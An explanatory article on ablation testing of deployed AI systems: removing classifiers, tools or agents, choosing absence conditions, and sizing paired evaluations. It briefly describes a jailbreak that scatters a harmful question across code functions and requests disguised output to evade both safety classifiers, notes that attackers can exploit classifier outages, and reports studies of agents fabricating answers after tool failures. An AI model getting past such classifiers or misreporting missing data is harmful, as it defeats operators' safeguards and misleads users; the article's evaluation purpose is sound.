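# Measuring how much an AI system depends on one component, such as a safety classifier or a tool

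## Components of an AI system and what their removal measures

A deployed AI system consists of a model, which is the large neural network that writes the answers, and the parts around it. These parts include written instructions, stored memory, substitute models, classifiers that screen for misuse, tools such as web search, and sometimes human reviewers. A component is any part that an operator can switch off separately. The full system is the deployed system with every component present.

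A removal test, which AI researchers usually call an ablation, runs the same tasks through the full system and through the system without one component, then compares the results. The difference measures how much the system depends on that component to be useful or safe. This helps operators decide beforehand whether to keep the service running when a classifier goes down or a tool times out.

### One request on its way through the system

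Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a software library has known security flaws. The operator's instructions, which set the assistant's role and limits, are placed before the user's question. An input classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, scores the request for misuse and can block it. If the request passes, the main model processes it and may call a tool, in this case a search of a vulnerability database. The agent software (the code through which a model carries out multi-step tasks) runs the search and returns the result. An output classifier checks the answer. If either classifier blocks, the system uses a fallback, which is either an answer from a weaker model or a refusal.

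Claude Fable is a public example of this arrangement. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that it describes as separate AI systems. When they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competitor, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable. More than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback. The November version, Fable 5.2, sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

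Some of the blocked requests are harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that in the week of the June launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Because the full system can change within days, a removal test needs to record the date and version of its baseline.

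The boundaries between components are partly a matter of choice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several generations of Anthropic's classifiers. The older design paired an input classifier with an output classifier that judged the answer on its own. Its successor is a single exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. To reduce computation, the team then split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a more accurate classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a linear function of the main model's internal activity. An evaluator could count the two stages as one component or as two. But the probe works only with the model whose activity it was trained on, so replacing the model also removes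 the probe.

A refusal can come from the main model or from a classifier, and anyone running a removal test has to tell the two apart. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* states that the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, while a classifier's block carries a machine-readable label. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response also includes the name of the model that produced it, so a developer can see when a fallback stepped in. Later turns of the same conversation can then go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so one block may change a series of answers.

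Evaluators who ignore these labels and read only the scores will mistake tasks the classifier blocked for tasks the model couldn't do. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the evaluation tool Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed.

### The removal test as a comparison

A removal test is a counterfactual comparison between how a system handles a request and how it would have handled the same request without one component, with everything else unchanged. An evaluator can run the request both ways, whereas a medical researcher cannot observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug. Models vary from run to run, so a single pair of answers proves little, but the average difference over many tasks estimates what the component contributes.

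A removal test has to keep everything else the same, which is hard. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms. Fable adds strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to organizations it has approved. Running both on the same tasks comes close to a removal test of those safeguards. Comparing the responses each model's customers receive would not isolate the safeguards' effect, because security firms and biomedical laboratories send different requests from the general public.

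*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the term "ablation" to the computer scientist Allen Newell, who borrowed it in 1975 from similar studies in biology. Newell was writing about speech recognition systems, whose builders had engineered every part but could not tell how much each one contributed to the result. The solution was to remove the parts one at a time and evaluate what remained. Many systems stop working without a given part, in which case researchers replace it with a crude substitute.

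Ablations are now routine in machine learning. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) observes that researchers frequently run them after the fact to show that a newly added module brings a measurable benefit. This is reasonable in a paper, but it is weak evidence about a deployed system, where the module may operate alongside other components, serve different users and face people who are trying to get around it.

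PublicAgent answers questions from open government data using four specialized agents, each a language model with its own task. They clarify the question, find a dataset, analyze it and write the report. Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025), in *PublicAgent*, removed agents in tests with 50 queries and five models. Removing the agent that finds data or the one that analyzes it made the system fail catastrophically, in 243 to 280 instances. The system still worked without the agent that clarifies the question or the one that writes the report, but the quality fell. A single average score would have obscured this difference.

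The same tests showed that an agent's usefulness depended heavily on the underlying model. The analysis agent's effectiveness measure ranged from 42% to 96% across the five models. Anthropic similarly reports that access to stored notes improved Fable 5's play in a card game three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Support software can also lose its value when the model changes. Earlier Claude models needed a complex set of helper programs to play the video game Pokémon, but Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone. A removal test therefore measures how much a component matters in a particular system, and after a change of model the old result is at best a guess.

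### An invented assistant

This section and later ones use a small invented assistant as an example, because real deployments have too many components to show the arithmetic clearly. The assistant has a model, an input classifier, an output classifier and a search tool.

The model declines 80% of harmful requests by itself. Each classifier blocks 90% of the harmful cases that reach it, and a block results in a refusal. On ordinary tasks, the assistant answers correctly 80% of the time with the search tool and 77% without it. For simplicity, we first assume that the classifiers never block an ordinary request and that the search tool has no effect on harmful ones, though neither assumption would hold in a real product.

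Two measures matter: accuracy on ordinary tasks, and the harm rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. With no classifiers, the harm rate is the 20% of requests that the model fails to decline. One classifier lets a tenth of that through:

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2%.

With both classifiers, and if their misses are independent, the harm rate is

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

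| Components present besides the model | Harm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 77% |
| Search tool | 20% | 80% |
| Search tool and one classifier | 2% | 80% |
| Both classifiers | 0.2% | 77% |
| Search tool and both classifiers (full system) | 0.2% | 80% |

Each row of the table is a value of a function. Write S for the set of components that are present and v(S) for the value of a chosen measure when exactly those components are running. The leave-one-out effect of component i is then

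v(all) − v(all without i).

For the search tool, this difference in accuracy is 80% − 77%, a gain of 3 percentage points. For the input classifier, the difference in harm rate is 0.2% − 2%, or −1.8 points, which means the classifier lowers harm. The model is also a component. Without it, this assistant answers nothing, so its harm rate and accuracy are both zero. A removal test therefore needs at least one measure of usefulness as well as a measure of safety, because removing the model would look like the best choice if harm rate were the only measure.

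A component's leave-one-out effect can be far smaller than its visible activity. For example, suppose a system receives 1,000 harmful requests. The input classifier blocks 900, and the model declines 80 of the remaining 100 and answers 20. The output classifier blocks 18 of those answers, so 2 reach the user. Without the input classifier, all 1,000 requests reach the model, which answers 200. The output classifier blocks 180 of those answers, so 20 reach the user. The full system's logs record 900 blocks by the input classifier, but its leave-one-out effect is only the 18 additional harmful answers that reach the user when it is removed.

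Removing either classifier alone raises the harm rate by 1.8 points, but removing both raises it by 19.8, because either one can prevent most of the harm that the other prevents. Removing one at a time therefore understates how much the system depends on the classifiers. Shapley values, which average a component's effect over all orders in which the components could be added, are one way to divide the joint effect between the two classifiers.

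The 0.2% also assumes independence, meaning that a harmful request that gets past the input classifier is no more likely than any other to get an answer from the model, and that the answer is no more likely to pass the output classifier. This assumption is generous, because attackers try to make it false. Cunningham and colleagues describe a single attack that gets past both classifiers. It scatters a harmful question across several functions in a piece of code, where an input classifier fails to recognize it, and then tells the model to reply in a disguised format that the output classifier misses. In the extreme case, where every harmful answer that would get past one classifier would also get past the other, the second classifier adds nothing and the full system's harm rate is 2%, ten times the figure in the table.

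### Need, improvement and absence

The importance of a component can mean how much the system needs it now, how much a better version would help, or how often it is missing. The leave-one-out effect measures only how much the system needs it now.

Reliability engineers, who study how failing parts bring down power plants and aircraft, have long distinguished how much a system needs a part from how much improving that part would help. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), written for the US nuclear regulator, defines a measure for each. "Risk achievement worth" expresses how important a feature is for keeping risk at its present level, which helps a plant operator decide what to maintain most carefully. "Risk reduction worth" expresses how much further the risk could fall, and is useful for choosing what to improve. There are several other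 such measures, and Rausand covers the common ones in *System Reliability Theory*.

In the invented assistant, removing the input classifier raises the harm rate from 0.2% to 2%, while replacing it with a perfect one lowers the rate to zero. The system depends heavily on this classifier but has very little to gain from a better one, at least while the misses are independent. Leave-one-out effect is therefore the wrong basis for ranking improvement projects. Removing the search tool lowers accuracy by 3 points, but that doesn't show how much a better tool would help. A better tool might add nothing or might fix many of the 20% of tasks that still fail, and the only way to find out is to try one.

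How often a component is missing is a separate fact, and it comes from operating records rather than from tests. Suppose the input classifier is down 1% of the time and requests pass unchecked while it is. The average harm rate becomes

0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.218%,

hardly more than before. Averages are a poor comfort here, though. During the outage the harm rate is ten times its normal level, and an attacker who notices can send everything then.

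AI systems can lose components during normal use. Anthropic warns developers that if the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the system does not try it and the user gets the refusal instead. A developer who tested only when demand was low would not see this. Only a classifier's block triggers the fallback, so when the main model is overloaded, the developer gets an error.

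The main model can also be unavailable for longer than a traffic spike lasts. Soon after the June 2026 launch, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because a jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards, had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models were back by July 1 and that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Customers who had built on Fable 5 temporarily lost the largest component of their system, and it returned with different safeguards.

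## Deciding what to remove and what takes its place

An engineer testing an assistant without its search tool could delete the tool from the list the model receives, swap it for a cheaper search engine, make every call return an error, or make every call return an empty list. These tests give different results, so a removal test needs an absence condition, an exact specification of what the system does when the component is missing. The engineer also has to decide where the component begins and ends.

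### Drawing the boundaries

AI systems do not come with a list of their components. To find which parts of agent software are redundant, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHARP*, first had to divide four existing agent systems by hand into between 18 and 48 parts each. They mostly followed the software's existing divisions, such as registered tools, blocks of instructions under their own headings, and distinct processing steps. They kept tightly coupled elements together, so a tool and its usage instructions counted as one part.

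If an evaluator deletes a search tool but leaves the instruction to search before answering, the model is told to do something it can't do. The test then measures the resulting confusion as well as the loss of the tool. Deleting the instruction and keeping the tool is also a valid test, but it measures what the instruction adds rather than what the tool adds.

Some parts are hard to switch off completely. In a shopping agent, one of the systems that Gao and colleagues divided, the list of tools appears both in the main instructions and in the prompt for every step, so deleting the first copy leaves the second. A small effect from that deletion would be little evidence of whether the model needs the list. Other parts have no "off" state. Switching off a step that summarizes old conversation means keeping the full conversation, and switching off a setting that retrieves 20 passages means going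 back to the default of 10.

A tool also includes more than the code the operator wrote. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a library of scientific tools, argues that the unit to audit is the whole chain from the agent through the wrapper (the code that translates the model's call) to the outside service. An inventory that lists only "search" leaves out several places where the chain can break in different ways. A dead connection usually produces an error, but a wrapper that drops half the results may return output that looks normal.

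When the test is meant to help plan for outages, parts that fail together should be removed together, as one component. Suppose an assistant's two safety classifiers run on the same server. Removing either classifier alone gives a harm rate of 2%, but a server failure removes both and gives 20%. The server is then the component worth testing, even though a diagram of the assistant's functions would not show it.

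### The absence conditions

| Absence condition | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The component and all mentions of it disappear | How would the system perform if it did not include this part? |
| Weaker version | A cheaper or older part does the same job | How much does the quality of this part matter? |
| Error | Calls to the tool return an explicit failure message | Does the system cope with a visible outage? |
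| Silent nothing | Calls appear to succeed but return no usable data | Does the system cope with an outage that nothing announces? |
| Failing open | Requests pass without the check | How much harm does the check prevent? |
| Failing closed | Requests stop at the missing check | How much service depends on the check being up? |
| Rerouting | A fallback handles the requests | How much quality does the fallback cost? |

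The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as a good response in each condition. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, separates tasks that the available tools could never accomplish from tasks where a necessary tool exists but keeps failing. The agent should acknowledge that it lacks the capability in the first case and report the failure in the second. An agent that combines other tools' results into an answer and presents it as complete fails in both cases.

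A model may keep calling a tool after it is deleted from the tool list. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, xLAM-2-8b, had to buy stock while the ordering tool was withheld. The model called the tool anyway, with correct arguments. When the test restored the tool at the next turn, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. The same pattern appeared in 92.3% of 78 audited failures. A test that removes a tool should therefore specify what a call to the missing tool returns and how the tool is restored.

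### One missing classifier, three results

Suppose the hypothetical assistant's input classifier stops running. With all its components, the assistant answers 80% of ordinary tasks correctly and has a harm rate of 0.2%.

If the check fails open, every request goes straight to the model. With only the output classifier left, the harm rate is 2%, as before, and accuracy stays at 80%. Letting a classifier fail open has the same effect as deleting it, provided no other component uses its score.

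If the check fails closed, the assistant refuses everything. The harm rate is zero and so is the accuracy.

Suppose rerouting sends all requests to an older model until the classifier is back. The older model answers 70% of ordinary tasks correctly. It gives a harmful answer to only 2% of harmful requests, mostly because it lacks the necessary knowledge, and the output classifier still blocks 90% of those answers. The harm rate is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, the same as before the outage.

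| Input classifier | Harm rate | Accuracy | What the outage costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.2% | 80% | – |
| Down, fails open | 2% | 80% | Safety |
| Down, fails closed | 0% | 0% | Service |
| Down, requests rerouted | 0.2% | 70% | Quality |

The rerouting result depends on the older model being bad at harmful tasks. If it answered 20% of harmful requests, as the main model does, rerouting would give a 2% harm rate and 70% accuracy, which is worse than failing open. Operators who plan to use a fallback need to test it on harmful requests too. They also need to check that an outage triggers it, since a fallback like Claude Fable 5's runs only when a classifier blocks a request.

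To compare the options, an operator also needs to know the mix of harmful and harmless requests. Suppose 100,000 requests arrive during the outage and 100 of them are harmful. Failing open gives 2 harmful answers on average and 79,920 correct ones. Rerouting gives 0.2 harmful answers and 69,930 correct ones, so it prevents 1.8 harmful answers but loses 9,990 correct ones. Failing closed prevents the remaining 0.2 harmful answers but loses the other 69,930 correct ones. Losing that many correct answers could be sensible if the harmful answers help someone build a weapon, but absurd if they are merely rude. The mix can also change during the outage. If attackers notice and send 10,000 harmful requests, failing open gives 200 harmful answers.

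### Why crude deletion can mislead

Developers tune the parts of a system to work together. Deleting one part can leave the others in conditions they weren't designed for, and the resulting damage is a poor measure of what the deleted part contributed.

PaperQA2, one of the systems Gao and colleagues tested, answers questions from scientific papers. It has a completion tool that only ends the run. Without this tool, the agent still produced an answer but could not stop normally. In one run the researchers inspected, it kept searching and answering until it ran out of steps. Measured by cost, the system depends heavily on the completion tool, though the tool adds nothing to the answer. A fairer test without the tool would end the run at the first answer.

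Some systems stop running altogether when a component is removed. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language models in which an orchestrator hands out the work and assembles the final answer. Earlier researchers often gave a team without its orchestrator a score of zero. The paper points out that this score mixes up how much the orchestrator contributes to the task with the fact that the other models can't run without it.

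They compared deleting an agent with a gentler intervention, which kept the agent's role but replaced its underlying model, GPT-5.4, with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how evenly importance was spread over the agents with a normalized entropy score, which reaches 1 when all agents matter equally. In centrally organized teams working on a planning task, the score was 0.93 under replacement but only 0.58 under deletion, which concentrated importance on roles the team could not do without. Asking a language model to imagine an agent's absence took fewer resources than either intervention, but the model's estimates were usually too optimistic.

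Choosing between deleting and replacing a component can reverse a practical recommendation. In a medical team of agents that the same researchers audited, replacing the models behind three selected agents raised the score on an ethics test by 4 percentage points without lowering diagnostic accuracy. Deleting three agents, chosen by their deletion scores, lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. An auditor who had tried only deletion would have concluded that intervening on individual agents could not improve the team's ethics score.

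### The same problem inside a neural network

Researchers who study how neural networks compute have dealt with this problem for years. The obvious way to remove part of a network is zero ablation, which sets the part's output to zero. Later parts still receive that zero as input, and they may never have received it during training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that in transformers, the networks behind language models, all the parts read from and write to a shared stream of numbers, so zeroing an irrelevant part can disturb a relevant one further along. Mean ablation, which substitutes the part's average output, is less disruptive.

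Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results. Suppose a part outputs 9 for half of all inputs and 11 for the other half, and the next part subtracts 10, so the final result is −1 or +1. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with 0, which makes the final result always −10. The squared error is then 81 or 121, which averages 101. Mean ablation replaces the output with 10, which makes the final result always 0 and the squared error 1. Both methods remove the same information, which is whether the output was 9 or 11. The other 100 units of error under zero ablation arise because 0 is far from the part's normal outputs.

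Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of damage "spoofing": the replacement value inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or as something it has never encountered. To reduce spoofing as far as possible, they replace the part's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(Mₐ(X), M(X))].

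Here M(X) is the full network's output on input X, Mₐ(X) is its output when the part always returns a, L measures the difference between the two outputs, and E is the average over inputs. In the small example, a* is 10. No replacement that ignores the input, even a random one, can do better on average than a*, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and a* is the best constant.

Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median part of the network, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation and only 11% as much as zero ablation, so almost nine tenths of that part's apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing. The exact figure is specific to one small model and one narrow task, and even the best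 constant may carry some false information.

An evaluator of a whole AI system can't calculate the best replacement for a search tool's output, but can try several messages in its place and keep the one that lowers the system's performance least. This is the right way to measure what the tool contributes, but not to predict the effect of an outage, because the evaluator doesn't choose what a real failure returns, and any confusion it causes is part of the outage's effect.

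### Announced and silent failures

Spoofing has a close equivalent in agents that use tools. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) broke a tool at the same point in each of 27 tasks and changed only what the tool returned. Four models attempted every version three times. When the tool returned partial, misleading data, the agents stated a false answer as fact in 35.2% of runs. The share was 19.8% when the tool returned a valid but empty result and 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable. Changing from partial data to the explicit report lowered the share from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the models, but only from 37% to 33% for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

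*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found that how a tool failed strongly affected how often the model answered dishonestly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to look up values in fictional company systems, so it could not know them from training, and the tool never returned anything usable. An answer counted as dishonest if the model presented a value it didn't have or invented a reason for withholding one. Across the 688 tasks in the main analysis, none of the answers was dishonest when the tool reported an error, compared with 8.1% when it returned an empty result and 45.3% when it reported success but returned a redacted value. "Silent failure" is therefore too coarse a description of an absence condition, because a placeholder in the answer field leads to far more dishonest answers than an empty field.

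In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks and introduced a single fault in most trials. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they caught the fault.

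When a tool was missing, the loss was noticed 91.2% of the time, but only 39.9% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. Kraishan writes that later calls behaved normally but also that no retry could undo the loss, so it is unclear whether the missing tool came back. Without knowing that, it is hard to apply the 39.9% to a real outage.

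In these experiments, any error message appeared after the agent had called the tool. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead deleted tools from the list before the task began. They ran three strong models on public test tasks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed those tools. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that 94.7% of a sample were impossible. The researchers told the agents to judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't, but didn't tell them which tools were missing. On average, GPT-5.5 carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks and the small Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Having one model plan the work and another carry it out reduced the rate to 2.6% for the best pair.

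Some agents solved supposedly impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of these cases, and in 91 the model had answered without calling any required tool, possibly because it had memorized the public test. A deletion test on such tasks will understate how much the system needs its tools for new tasks.

Telling a model that a tool has failed also has a limited effect, because the model can still answer from memory. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) removed the passages that answered each question from a Wikipedia search index. An ordinary search tool then returns irrelevant passages without indicating that the search failed. On one set of 257 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it didn't know in 15.6% of cases with this tool. The share rose to 25.3% when the tool returned an empty list, to 34.2% when it returned a short explanation that it had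 found nothing reliable, and to 69.6% when it also suggested rephrasing the query or answering "unknown".

The explanation had little effect on the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, raising their average share of "unknown" answers from 1.4% to 3.2% across two sets of questions. They answered from memory instead, and were right on 39% of the questions. An instruction in the system prompt, which the operator writes, raised the share to 17.3%. Results from weaker agents therefore don't reliably apply to stronger ones, and most of the agents in these experiments were small or fairly old models.

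Even the position of an error message can matter. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) left a temporary error in its usual place, the tool's reply. Five of six mid-sized open models repeated the call at most 37% of the time, though repeating it was the right response. They then repeated the error in a separate note after the failed call, with advice on what to do next. On one public benchmark, the note raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, though some of the gain may come from the advice. On Kraishan's tasks it made no measurable difference. The description of an absence condition for a failing tool should include the wording of the error message, where it appears and whether the failed call stays in the conversation.

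### The immediate effect and the effect after retuning

All the effects so far are immediate, meaning that one component is missing and the others stay as they were. If the component is missing for long, the operator will adapt the rest of the system by rewriting instructions, moving thresholds or retraining a model. The retuned effect is the difference that remains after these changes.

Suppose the operator of the invented assistant permanently removes the input classifier. The harm rate immediately rises from 0.2% to 2%. The operator then makes the output classifier stricter, so that it blocks 95% of harmful answers instead of 90%, but also 3% of answers to ordinary tasks. The harm rate falls to 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%, and accuracy falls to 0.97 × 80% = 77.6%. With retuning, removing the input classifier therefore raises the harm rate by 0.8 points and lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, instead of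 raising the harm rate by 1.8 points with no change in accuracy.

The immediate effect is the right measure for an unexpected outage, when nobody has time to adjust anything, while the retuned effect is better suited to deciding whether to retire a component or build a system without it. A long outage involves both. For example, customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 felt the immediate effect on the first day and could reduce it over the following days by adapting their instructions to another model.

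Retuning can make a large difference. Sethi and colleagues added a short instruction that required the model to declare, before answering, whether the tool had returned a usable value, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Training can also help. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a project that trained agents on examples with injected tool errors and raised their recovery rate from about 24% to 90%. But new instructions don't fix every failure. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to invent values, the share of false answers fell after explicit errors. After partial data, which gave the agents no sign that anything was missing, it went from 38% to 40%.

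A retuned comparison is fair only if the full system gets the same amount of tuning. Otherwise, an operator who improves the instructions while removing a tool may credit the removal with gains that the new instructions would have brought with the tool still in place. The tuning tasks should be separate from the final measurement tasks. Sethi and colleagues chose their added instruction using half of their 16 subject areas, then tested it once on the other half.

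## Choosing the measures and the number of tests

After deciding what happens when a component is missing, an evaluator must choose what to measure and how many tasks to use. Each measure needs its own test cases, and some measures need far more than others.

### Five measures

| Measure | What it counts | Test cases it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of ordinary tasks the system completes correctly | Ordinary tasks with a checkable result |
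| Harm rate | Share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer | Harmful requests, including attempts to get around the safeguards |
| Wrongful refusals | Share of harmless requests the system refuses or blocks | Harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones |
| Cost | Money or tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per task | The same ordinary tasks |
| Delay | Time until the answer arrives | The same ordinary tasks, under realistic load |

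Wrongful refusals are worth counting separately, because the remedy may be to loosen a classifier rather than improve the model. Cost per task can be misleading when removing a component makes the system give up early. Suppose 100 tasks cost $4 and produce 80 correct answers, and without the component they cost $3 and produce 50. The cost per task has fallen by a quarter, but the cost per correct answer has risen from 5 cents to 6. For delay, the slowest cases matter as well as the median, because the median can be low even when some users wait ten minutes.

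A success score can miss large changes in an agent's token use. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept one model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of the agent software Qwen Code on 50 programming tasks, twice each. Success averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend, but token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. Every example of degradation they document had passed the project's automated checks, which tested whether the code worked, not how well the agent performed. The rise in token use is a firmer finding than the lack of a trend in success, because a test with only 50 tasks could easily have missed a slow improvement.

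### A portfolio agent without its information

The choice of measure can determine whether removing a component has a visible effect. Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, tested an AI agent that managed a portfolio of US shares, making decisions every two weeks over a year of historical data. They measured financial performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. The full agent scored 2.26, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across repeated runs, so they treated changes smaller than 0.42 as noise.

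They then switched off the modules that supply news, macroeconomic data and quantitative analysis. The Sharpe ratio rose by 0.16 on average, well within the noise. But a measure of the agent's attention, which Qu and Chen call Acuity, came out at −0.01:

Acuity = ρ(trades, informative signals) − ρ(trades, distracting signals).

Here ρ is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The informative signals are price momentum, earnings surprises and news sentiment. The distracting signals are volatility and a short-term price indicator of little use to an agent trading every two weeks. An Acuity of zero means the agent's proposed trades follow the informative signals no more closely than the distracting ones.

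Qu and Chen describe this as a collapse that returns alone would not reveal, but their evidence is weaker than the word "collapse" suggests. With all its modules, the same agent averaged an Acuity of only 0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero either. Switching off memory and reflection, which supply no market signals, also gave −0.01. A version with nearly everything removed scored 0.22, which they attribute to how the measure works without the optimizer. Removing the three information modules changed other records of the agent's work more. Its written analysis shrank to 61% of the full agent's, and the number of signals it weighed fell to 59%. Some of this reduction was inevitable, because an agent without a news feed has no news to weigh.

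The returns were a poor test too. The US market rose 27% over the year, so almost any sensible portfolio did well, and limits on the agent's trades probably reduced the damage from its worst decisions. The information modules might be useful in a crash, but the test period did not include one. The criterion for an effect was also odd, because a removal counted only if all its runs fell outside the noise band. Adding runs can only widen their range, so extra testing makes this criterion harder to meet, whereas it narrows a confidence interval.

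### The number of tasks

The invented assistant from the earlier sections answers 80% of ordinary tasks correctly with its search tool and 77% without it. The number of tasks needed to detect that drop depends on the chosen significance level and power. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

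If the two versions of the assistant receive different tasks, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The squared term is about 7.85, so

n = 7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1771) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940.

That makes 5,880 runs to test one component. Because the difference is squared, smaller effects need many more tasks, and detecting a fall of 1 point would take about 25,600 per version.

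Running both versions on the same tasks is much cheaper. Most tasks are easy or hard for both versions, and these drop out of the comparison. Suppose 6% of tasks fail only without the tool and 3% fail only with it, perhaps because a search result misled the model. Write b and c for these two shares. The number of pairs is then

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)² = 7.85 × 0.0891 / 0.0009 ≈ 780.

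This takes 1,560 runs, about a quarter as many. The evaluator would expect about 47 tasks to fail only without the tool and 23 to fail only with it. The estimated fall would be 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 5.1.

Pairing saves less when the two systems have less in common. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared different open models on public tests and found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, against 3.8 in the search-tool example. Many statistical calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, and Kotawala warns against adjusting their answer by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two systems' results. With three of the five calculators and formulas Kotawala checked, this gives half the correct number. In the search-tool example, it would give about 390 pairs,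 and a test of that size would miss the 3-point fall about half the time.

For small samples, McNemar's exact test works directly from the tasks on which the two versions differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, in which one method succeeds alone on 8 and the other succeeds alone on 1. If the methods were equally good, each of these 9 tasks would be a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is

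2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.039,

just under the usual 5%.

The shares b and c are unknown before the test, but an evaluator can estimate them from a pilot of about 100 tasks. The sample size should then be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would change a decision, not chosen to match the effect the pilot showed.

### Repeated runs

The same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of twelve agent configurations ten times on 500 software bugs. A configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, the model wrote the same 93 tokens in both runs and then chose slightly different words for its next step. That led to different searches, and only one run fixed the bug.

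A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses words. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, and it lowered one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because the evaluator would then be measuring a different system.

Repeating each task and averaging the results is safer. For a paired comparison with n tasks and K runs of each version, Miller's formula for the variance of the estimated effect comes to

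(V + W/K) / n.

V measures how much the true effect differs from task to task, and W is the combined run-to-run noise of the two versions. Running each task more times reduces W but not V. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about agents.

Real agents can be noisier than the search-tool example assumes. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran the same release twice, the two runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, more than the 9% assumed above for two *different* versions. Suppose the versions with and without the search tool disagree on 15% of tasks, 9% in one direction and 6% in the other. The test then needs about 1,300 pairs, or 2,600 runs. If W is 0.123, that leaves 0.026 for V. Running every task five times with each version gives

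n = 7.85 × (0.026 + 0.123/5) / 0.0009 ≈ 440.

So the evaluator needs only a third as many tasks, but 4,400 runs. Adding new tasks is a better use of runs as long as good ones are available.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical noise level, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those figures apply to differences on the same 500 bugs. An operator can't tell from them alone whether the difference would hold for the tasks users bring next month, because that also depends on V.

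### Related tasks

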